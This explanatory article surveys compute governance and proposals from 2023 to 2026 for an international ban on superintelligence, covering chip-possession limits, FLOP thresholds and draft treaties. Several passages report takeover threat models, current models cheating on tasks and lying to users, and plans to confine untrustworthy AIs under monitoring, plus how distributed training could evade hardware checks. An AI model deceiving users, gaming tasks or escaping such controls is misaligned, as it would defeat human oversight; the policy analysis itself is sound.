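# Government limits on large AI hardware and proposals for an international prohibition

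## Why computer chips are the proposed point of control

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing hardware it runs on. Governments already use mild forms of it. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and the European Union places extra obligations on companies that train very large models. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to go much further and use control over chips to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The best-known proposal is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which suggests making it illegal to hold more than about eight of the most advanced 2024 chips without international monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*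 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty with similar aims, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads and Yudkowsky co-founded.

### Chips, training and inference

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. A computer trains the model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and gradually adjusting the parameters. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Both training and inference consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can easily be split into small multiplications that a machine can do at the same time.

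AI chips, which descend from graphics processors for video games, do many of these multiplications in parallel. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) reports that a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to classify cats in 2012, and that a year later researchers did the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors. Nvidia's H100 is now the usual example of an AI chip, and people measure the combined speed of different chips in H100-equivalents.

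Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. A training run's size is its total FLOP, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) likens to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that speed, one A100 would take roughly a thousand years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which the EU's extra duties begin, and 10,000 of them would take a little over five weeks.

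Developers train frontier models, the most capable of their time, on thousands of linked chips. The chips have to exchange results throughout training, so they normally sit together in a datacentre with fast connections between them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calculated that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Amazon's cloud division had recently announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Running one copy of a finished model, known as inference, takes far fewer chips, perhaps a few dozen, but a popular service runs a great many copies. Amazon's cloud division has estimated that inference makes up 90% of its machine-learning workload. The same chips can do either job, so an inspector cannot tell from a count of them whether they are training models or running them.

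### The danger that the limits are meant to prevent

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. In Scher and colleagues' account, the risk starts with how developers make AI. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can read its billions of parameters well enough to explain a given choice or install a chosen goal. Training does make systems better at pursuing goals of some kind, and current models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. A system far more capable than humans, with whatever goals it happened to acquire in training, could take control permanently. It might then kill humans to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include human survival. Nobody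 could correct the mistake afterwards, so the proponents want to prevent anyone from building the first such system.

Many experts give lower odds. Scher and colleagues cite around 10% as a common figure. In a 2023 survey, researchers from leading AI conferences were asked to assume that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Of those who responded, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, so most put it lower. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10% chance would justify the MIRI draft.

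### Chips compared with data, code and people

An AI project needs data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people, and a government that wants to stop the project must control at least one of these. Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for controlling computing power.

Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because they are easy to copy. Once someone publishes them, others can download and share them at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Researchers are hard to control for different reasons, since civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to them and nobody has a good measure of talent.

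A chip that one person is using is unavailable to others, and whoever holds it can cut off their access by disconnecting it. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. A large cluster needs a permit, up to several billion dollars, and a building that may span several football fields, with a power supply to match. Only a few firms make the most advanced chips, so a regulator has few manufacturers to monitor. The largest projects have also become more conspicuous as they have grown. Between 2010 and 2023, the computing that went into notable models doubled about every six months, while performance per dollar doubled only about every two years, and developers made up the difference by buying more chips. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive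 and hard to produce.

The first proponents of this case acknowledged that it has gaps. An owner could put a datacentre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding it would not reveal what its chips were computing. Sastry and colleagues also did not propose a prohibition. Several of them worked at OpenAI, and they disagreed about which of their policy options were desirable. They advised governments to leave small-scale computing out of any controls, which is in tension with a limit of eight chips.

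Controlling chips also does little unless a model's ability depends on them. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the estimated training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark. Among the best models, greater training compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. Across all 809, it explained only 32% of the variation, and most of the rest came from developers' own methods and the peculiarities of individual models. Two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in the performance they got from a given amount of computing.

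The frontier result depends on very few models. The best early model in the data is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, so the data probably overstate how fast computing power grew at the frontier. The compute estimates are also based only on parameters and training data, and leave out computing power used for inference. Still, the evidence fits the basic claim of compute governance for those years, that developers reached the frontier mainly by using far more computing power.

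### Why a limit on size stands in for a limit on ability

Nobody can reliably tell before training what an AI model will be able to do, so a government that feared superintelligence could not simply forbid dangerous abilities and let harmless models grow to any size, though that would be ideal. Scaling laws, which relate training compute to a model's error on its training task (for a language model, usually predicting the next word), forecast that error well. They are much less useful for predicting particular skills, some of which appear suddenly as models grow. Sastry and colleagues note that some researchers attribute this suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for coming close to the answer of a maths problem, while others reply that getting the answer exactly right is what counts in practice.

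*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends compute as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk and argues that tests of a finished model miss dangers nobody has thought of. For superintelligence, the larger problem is that testing can happen only once the system exists. *Keep the Future Human* warns that there would then be pressure to use it and a temptation to leak or steal it. A developer can estimate a training run's FLOP count, the total number of calculations it uses, before the run begins. Heim and Koessler point out that an outside party such as a cloud company can check the count without learning the developer's secrets.

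Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, so they argue for a low limit. They propose 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025.

### Compute as a poor proxy for danger

Hooker agrees that nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale, but draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that without such predictions nobody can justify a particular threshold, and neither the US executive order of 2023 (10²⁶ FLOP) nor the EU's AI Act (10²⁵) justified its number. She adds that the relation between size and performance keeps shifting. Aya 23 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Better data and training methods account for much of this shift, and a new architecture could suddenly undermine any threshold. Thresholds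 also encourage evasion. The US order set a lower limit of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which a developer could avoid by keeping such data below half of the total.

Her point about what happens after training has become stronger since. A developer can let a finished model reason step by step, or generate many answers and pick the best, and a training threshold doesn't count the compute this uses. Even Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, accept estimates that enhancements after the main training run can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that heavy inference could lift a model from below a threshold to the level of those above it, but that a model of GPT-4's level with 100,000 times the usual inference might be unable to use most of it. According to *Beyond Training*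 (2026), every existing regime still bases its duties on training and none on inference. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is another way around a threshold, since it typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes.

Small models can already do harm. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated that ten Nvidia V100s, an old chip sold second-hand on eBay, could run every disinformation, fraud and deepfake campaign he modelled. Ordinary commercial and academic workloads needed more computing than these campaigns, so a threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop ordinary work. This matters for AI policy in general, but less for a limit aimed at superintelligence, which can succeed without stopping such campaigns.

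Heim and Koessler respond to Hooker by granting that compute is a crude proxy but defending it as a first filter. The threshold identifies models that deserve a closer look, and evaluating each model then determines what its developer must do. Tests of ability track risk better, but they come too late to serve as the filter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well, and that requiring developers to register a model does little damage if the threshold is set in the wrong place. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some researchers would avoid compute thresholds and others would use them only alongside closer measures of risk.

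This defence works for a reporting duty, but a prohibition would apply on the basis of the compute figure alone. Heim and Koessler say that compute alone should generally not determine which measures a developer has to take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against using compute thresholds directly to make high-stakes decisions. Hooker's alternative would not support a ban either. She would direct scrutiny at the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked on several measures, so the cutoff would rise as models advance and would not halt their development.

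Supporters of a ban have to rely on the argument that a limit set too high could kill everyone, while one set too low would deprive people of useful models. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will find that a lot to give up. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and a ban at 10²⁴ would forbid new models of that size and many smaller ones. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute tracked performance most closely at the frontier, and that better methods could replace much of it lower down. A ban would hold training well below the present frontier, where compute is a weaker proxy for performance, and would leave developers with better methods as their main way to make progress. Scher and colleagues recognize this problem and would restrict algorithm research as well as hardware.

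### Limits on owning, training and selling

Restrictions on hardware come in three kinds, and proposals often combine them.

A possession limit applies to a collection of chips regardless of how its owner uses them. The book's eight-chip limit is an example. The MIRI draft sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Anything larger is a "covered chip cluster" and must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. The 2023 US order included a much milder requirement to report computing clusters above a certain speed. Because chips are used for both training and inference, a possession limit constrains both, which partly answers the objection about inference.

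A limit on training runs applies to one use of the chips and is set as a total number of FLOP, called a training threshold. The EU's threshold triggers duties but doesn't prohibit anything, and the American one worked the same way until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order that set it. The MIRI draft would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards. Enforcing such a rule requires knowing what the chips are doing and for how long, which is much harder than counting them.

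Controls on manufacture and sale act before a buyer has any chips. They need the cooperation of only a few firms, but they cannot reach chips that customers already own. Export controls, which ban sales to named countries or require a license for them, are an example already in use, and the MIRI draft would aim them mainly at states that stay outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues use all three kinds of control because each depends on the others. Inspectors cannot enforce a training limit on chips they have not found, and a search for existing chips achieves little if new ones leave the factory untracked.

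## Proposals for an international prohibition, 2023 to 2026

### Yudkowsky's article and Miotti's treaty

In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign it. He thought a six-month halt was better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in TIME on 29 March, argued that governments should "shut down all the large GPU [graphics processor] clusters", as quoted by Futurism. It also argued that they should cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and lower the cap over the years as better methods let developers do more with less. Under its proposals, governments would track every GPU sold and be willing to use an airstrike against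 a datacentre that defied the ban.

These demands cover the possession of chips, their use in training and their sale. *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* gave no figure for the ceiling. Near the end, Yudkowsky accepted that policymakers would agree to such large demands only if they came to believe that business as usual would kill their own children.

In November 2023, Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, put a similar demand into treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). States would forbid anyone, including their own armed forces, to develop, deploy, transfer, possess or use an AI system above the Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between the Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits, information security and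 forecasts of dangerous abilities. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much computing was used to develop them.

The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so as worded it would also apply to existing models trained above the threshold, and companies would have to switch them off. The treaty does not limit how many chips anyone may hold. States would only have to report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware, and allow checks on them and searches for secret ones.

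Enforcement would depend on an agency that the signatories would promise to negotiate the creation of in good faith after the treaty took effect. Until it existed, each state would police its own developers and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. The signatories would also meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved.

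Once founded, the agency would take over adjusting both thresholds. It would also study highly powerful AI systems, and it could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that superintelligence could be built and deployed safely. The agency would therefore both run the research and judge whether it had succeeded.

### Aguirre's caps and the "Pause Button"

Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human, published in 2025, proposes far higher caps. It would set a hard limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any output of an AI model, a thousand times Miotti's figure, and a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed at which a model may run, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report any model that exceeded a hundredth of either cap. National governments would impose the caps on AI systems in their territory and could adjust them. The speed limit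 applies to finished models, so it would also restrict how much computing power a company could use to get more out of a permitted model.

Aguirre could set the caps so high because he aimed them only at runaway superintelligence. He accepts that a cap would have to be quite low to stop human-level AI capable of serious damage to society, and he would deal with those systems mainly through liability law. Developers would face strict liability for any system that combines high capability, generality and autonomy, meaning they would pay for harm even if no one was careless. In some cases their staff would face criminal charges. Systems that lack one of these properties would be treated more leniently. Aguirre expects most companies to avoid building systems with all three until they can show that they are safe. He would add a licensing agency later, since he thinks liability is the wrong tool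 for large risks to the public.

Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of the danger will consider this weak protection. Until the licensing agency was running, a company that wrongly believed its system was safe could proceed under the cap, and liability would not help because no court could award damages after human extinction.

Unlike Miotti's treaty, the international agreement proposed in *Keep the Future Human* would come only after the United States and China had each decided, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence. It would assure each country that the other was keeping to its decision.

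*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, from the same year, describes how a temporary halt could be carried out with a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let authorities stop any training run above a threshold. The paper does not choose the threshold, and mentions 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster only as figures that regulatory proposals often cite. One of its eight authors, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to the campaign group PauseAI.

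Their more original suggestion is a way to revise a threshold once a government has one. Regulators would give new models a broad set of ability tests and lower the threshold when a model matched earlier results with less computation. The tests would only have to measure how much more developers were getting out of each FLOP, not detect dangerous abilities. The authors still want a substantial safety margin, because such tests are imprecise. They took most of the controls from earlier work at MIRI, and they compare the whole scheme to a tax system, in which lawmakers define what people owe, employers withhold it in advance and auditors look for cheats afterwards.

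### The book's limit of eight chips

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book proposed the best-known limit, around eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. They offer eight as an example of a clearly safe figure and do not calculate it.

The limit Yudkowsky and Soares propose applies only to chips that nobody is monitoring. A company could hold thousands of chips in a supervised datacentre, subject to whatever rules governed their use. A review that omits this condition wrongly presents the proposal as a ban on owning more than eight chips. On the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the complaint that they advocate controlling how many advanced AI chips individuals can own. They reply that they do want such control, but they state the limit as "more than (say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs from 2024".

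They concede that the rule would make it harder for a few people to make progress on interesting projects. But nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so it would affect few private individuals. In the same answer they call for a ban on research, because they think people could study existing language models, learn something about how intelligence works, and use it to invent algorithms efficient enough to evade any monitoring of hardware.

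### The MIRI agreement

The book leaves open who would do the monitoring and who would set the number. MIRI's technical governance team was already working on both questions when the book came out. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared several courses governments might take. The world could carry on with light regulation much like today's, one country could build advanced AI and use it to control everyone else's development, or rival states could hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They judged that all three carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They favoured an approach they call Off Switch and Halt, in which governments build the ability to stop dangerous AI work and then use it.

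In an August 2025 talk called *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher still presented the treaty as work in progress. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a page on the book's website, says that members of both houses of the US Congress had asked what legislation would help, and offers the team's draft as one answer. It describes the draft as a starting point written by people who are not policy experts.

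The draft exists in two versions with very different governance structures. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, would create an International Superintelligence Agency modelled on existing arms-control bodies. Every member state would have a vote in its general conference. An Executive Council of 15 would take most decisions by simple majority, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Neither the United States nor China would have a veto, so a majority could order a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a site of a suspected violation, over either country's objection.

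The agency's director-general could change the training thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of forbidden research immediately if waiting would be a security risk. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. This would let the agency respond quickly if somebody discovered a much more efficient training method.

In a paper published in November, Scher and colleagues propose putting the United States and China in charge instead. The two countries would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. Neither country could outvote the other, so each would in effect have a veto. They could later admit other states with significant power or strong control over some part of AI development. Scher and colleagues argue that the United States and China have to agree to any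 such deal anyway, and that a treaty is easier to change when few parties must consent.

A two-member council could deadlock when it was most needed, for instance if one member suspected the other of cheating. The November draft partly addresses this by letting each country gather its own evidence and giving special support to those efforts. It does less for other states, which would accept limits on their AI industries set by Washington and Beijing in return for benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure. States not persuaded by these benefits would face economic sanctions.

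Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement must eventually cover all countries. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Both versions set the same limits, 10²⁴ FLOP for new training runs and 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters. According to a footnote in the website draft, 16 is twice the book's figure but likely still safe for some time. The training limit matches Miotti's from two years earlier, but it permits more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025 would achieve what took about nine times as much in late 2023. Unlike Miotti, Scher and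 colleagues would let people keep using existing models.

The website draft adds limits on how much developers can improve those existing models. It counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, and caps each post-training run at 10²³ FLOP. Developers planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The developer could proceed if the agency did not reply within thirty days, although the agency could extend this deadline. The Council could allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

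The agreement would restrict research aimed at more capable general AI and any research that would undermine verification. The proposal describes restricting research as normally a bad idea but unavoidable in this case.

The November draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They do not specify an exact test but suggest some conditions to meet before the agreement ends. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, should have a years-long record of solving problems, and experts should agree that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence. States should have strong controls against misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project should be ready to proceed with caution. World leaders might also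 want answers to mass unemployment and concentrated power first.

They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but argue that it might also be too short, and that leaders could always end a long agreement early. They also admit that the agreement may fail before the danger has passed. Leaders might then have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves.

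They also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could expose sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the rest in stages.

### Two essays of 2026

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky summarised his organisation's draft treaty. Governments would collect all the expensive specialised chips used to create and run large AIs in a limited number of datacentres, and allow their use only under international supervision. This would let large clusters keep operating, whereas in 2023 he had wanted them shut down.

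Yudkowsky spends most of the essay arguing that nothing less than an international law would work. A superintelligence built in Iceland would endanger people everywhere, so a town or country that banned datacentres would be no safer. Removing a single company or researcher would achieve little either, because others would buy the chips and make the discoveries a few months later. He contrasts this with cutting carbon emissions, where closing one power station does a little good. If governments stopped 5% of AI research, he argues, everyone would still die, only slightly later. He rejects individual violence against AI companies as wrong, and also as useless for the same reason. The argument assumes that the danger is as great as he thinks, but it explains why campaigners who share that belief put little faith in local measures.

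Miotti, by then the head of the campaign group ControlAI, published an essay in the online magazine Persuasion in June. He asked the United States to prohibit the development of superintelligence at home and to seek an international agreement that does the same, with verification. His 2023 treaty proposal set many thresholds, but the essay gives no limit for chips or FLOP. He argues that a prohibition could be enforced because one company makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those chips, and the largest datacentres are visible to satellites. He calls for acting soon, warning that this advantage is temporary and that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence might be too small to monitor.

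### Plan A and the case against a full stop

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, which accepts superintelligence as an eventual goal. The group presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The plan is a detailed story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

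The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of the plan, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, and both send inspectors to the factories. They then find existing chips and move them to licensed datacentres that the other side can audit. The project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander adds that software on the chips would eventually let either government halt the chips' work at any time. Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for datacentres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but would have little say.

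Up to this point Plan A resembles the MIRI agreement. *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that the plan also begins with a worldwide pause in new training. In the early 2030s, however, training resumes under a limit on how capable AIs can be, which the two governments raise together. They stop again when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use very large numbers of these AIs to work on making a superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo would prohibit rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AIs speed up research into better AIs, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a podcast with him. Companies would have to publish their algorithms, whereas the MIRI agreement would forbid much of the research behind them.

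The AI Futures Project calls a complete stop "Plan S" and gives several reasons for preferring its own plan. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse. The START agreements on American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear weapons lasted decades, but the two countries let the last one expire in 2026. A collapse after a long halt could restart the race under worse conditions. A government might also have hidden the missing 1.5% of chips, and the project calculates that a secret programme using them could produce an intelligence explosion after a little over a decade. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until a dangerous model needed only the hardware of a university department.

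Scher and colleagues had already argued against relying on AIs to solve the safety problem. Early human-level systems might not be good enough at safety research, and systems that were good enough would be more dangerous to create. Either kind might pursue its own goals. Once a model can automate AI research, a government has to control how people use it as well as what they train, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

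Under Plan A, the AIs would be confined because they may be untrustworthy. Their datacentres would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did. Alexander says that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan depends on governments stopping AI development at the right level of ability. That is hard to promise because a new model's abilities are difficult to predict.

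The AI Futures Project considers the choice close. It advises people to prefer a full stop if they think the US-Chinese deal would be stable and more capable AIs would add little to safety, and Plan A if they think the opposite. It thinks even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within about a decade.

The hardware left after a collapse would be a problem for Plan A too, because the plan involves building many new datacentres. It would put China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival power could easily seize them, so that each government would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, concedes that the building programme is worthwhile only if fast progress brings large benefits and the still untried methods for verification and for destroying the chips are reliable.

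The same objection applies less strongly to the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, which leaves existing chips in place. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, they write, a country that decided to break the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They kept the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and accepted a shorter breakout time.

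### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it limits | Size of the limit | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Large clusters, training runs; tracks GPU sales | No figure; the training ceiling falls over time | States, by agreement | Indefinitely |
| Miotti, November 2023 | Developing, holding and using large models | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; regulation from 10²¹ | Yearly conference, later an agency | Until the agency has evidence that superintelligence is safe to build |
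| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Total computation and running speed of models | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP per second | National governments, under an international agreement | No fixed period; caps adjustable |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025 | Large training runs | Not chosen | Regulators advised by an expert panel | Temporary, no period given |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book, with If Anyone Builds It, 2025 | Unmonitored chips; AI research | About eight H100s | An international authority monitors | No period given |
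| MIRI agreement, by Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training, unmonitored clusters, AI research | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval from 10²²; 16 H100-equivalents | US-Chinese Executive Council with a technical body | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades |
| *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, April 2026 | Location and use of specialised AI chips | No figure | International supervisors | No period given |
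| Miotti in Persuasion, June 2026 | Development of superintelligence | No figure | States, by agreement | No period given |
| Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, July 2026 | AI chips, training and the ability of new models | A ceiling on ability that rises over time | The United States and China jointly | Superintelligence delayed to about 2040 |

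## How many chips anyone may hold without monitoring

### From a limit on training to a limit on chips

The size of a training run is the speed of the chips multiplied by the time they spend on it. A government that wants to forbid runs above a certain size can therefore limit each holder's unmonitored chips to a number too small to finish one in a reasonable time. Scher and colleagues arrived at their limit of 16 H100-equivalents partly in this way. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s would need about two years to complete a forbidden run.

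The MIRI agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. In the November draft, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the monitored runs in writing. Further training of an existing model could not exceed 10²³ FLOP. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. No government could recall all the copies, but Scher and colleagues think governments could stop people from changing these models much.

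The thresholds count fine-tuning as training, and also large automated searches for the best settings if these change the model's parameters.

### What counts as a cluster

A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. One H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at half precision, a format that stores each number in 16 bits, so the speed limit is 15,824 trillion operations per second. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, counting only the fast memory attached to the chips.

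Chips belong to the same networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between the machines that hold them add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- Their owners have networked them to work on a task together.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains the choice of 25 gigabits, which is slower than the links between AI chips in a datacentre but faster than almost any internet connection to a home or ordinary workplace, so people would not form a cluster by accident. The third condition covers distributed training, in which someone trains one model on many small sets of chips joined by slower connections. MIRI added the memory limit in April 2026 because it had found this method was still too easy to hide. It estimates that, with the change, a cheat would have to use five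 times as many sites and spend nearly twice as much.

Two servers with eight H100s each in one building are exactly at the limit, and a third would exceed it. The limit also applies to chips not sold for AI, so a large enough collection of gaming cards would count too, although MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

The agreement limits the size of each cluster, not the total number of chips an owner may have. A company could keep 16 H100s in each of several cities, provided it did not link them, move chips between sites to avoid monitoring or use them for forbidden training. Yudkowsky and Soares's limit of eight applies to the total an individual owns, so the two proposals differ by more than the gap between eight and 16.

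Owners who went over the limit would keep their chips, but under monitoring. A large datacentre could stay where it was, in private hands, with monitors. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger datacentre and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so the limit would affect some universities.

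### How long a forbidden run would take

An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and performs nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips also spend part of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume that they achieve 50% of their top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The speed of 16 H100s is then:

16 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

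Dividing 10²² FLOP by this speed gives about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. The same calculation works for other collections of chips.

| Hardware | Time to 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (cap on further training) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
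| 100 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | 15 hours | 6 days | 9 weeks |

The GB200 NVL72, a server rack in wide use in 2026, holds 72 of Nvidia's newer chips. Each chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ half-precision operations per second, two and a half times the speed of an H100, so the rack comes to about 180 H100-equivalents. That is eleven times the limit, and just seven of the chips would exceed it.

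These times depend on the precision of the arithmetic, because the agreement counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation. With 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s would need four years to reach the ban. Some newer chips also support 4-bit numbers, which could cut the time to one year for hardware of the same official size, if developers can train good models with them.

The possession limit protects the two lower thresholds much less. Scher and colleagues accept that people could reach 10²² FLOP on undeclared chips. The cap on further training looks more vulnerable, since someone could download a powerful published model and exceed the cap in ten weeks on unmonitored hardware. Inspectors would have to learn of it another way, such as from an informant. Even at 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit works by slowing training down. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI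 agreement* describes a 730-day run as unprecedentedly long, but claims only that somebody might detect it.

### How the training limit compares with existing models and laws

Outside estimates put the training compute for GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the MIRI limit. For xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, they put it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the limit. Sixteen H100s would need about 40 years to train GPT-4 and about a thousand years to train Grok 4.

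The limit would also stop much smaller projects. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI estimates that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, which many start-ups and some universities could afford.

Scher and colleagues point to arms-control treaties that set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Those treaties removed existing weapons, while the MIRI agreement would leave the larger models in use and ban training new ones of the same size.

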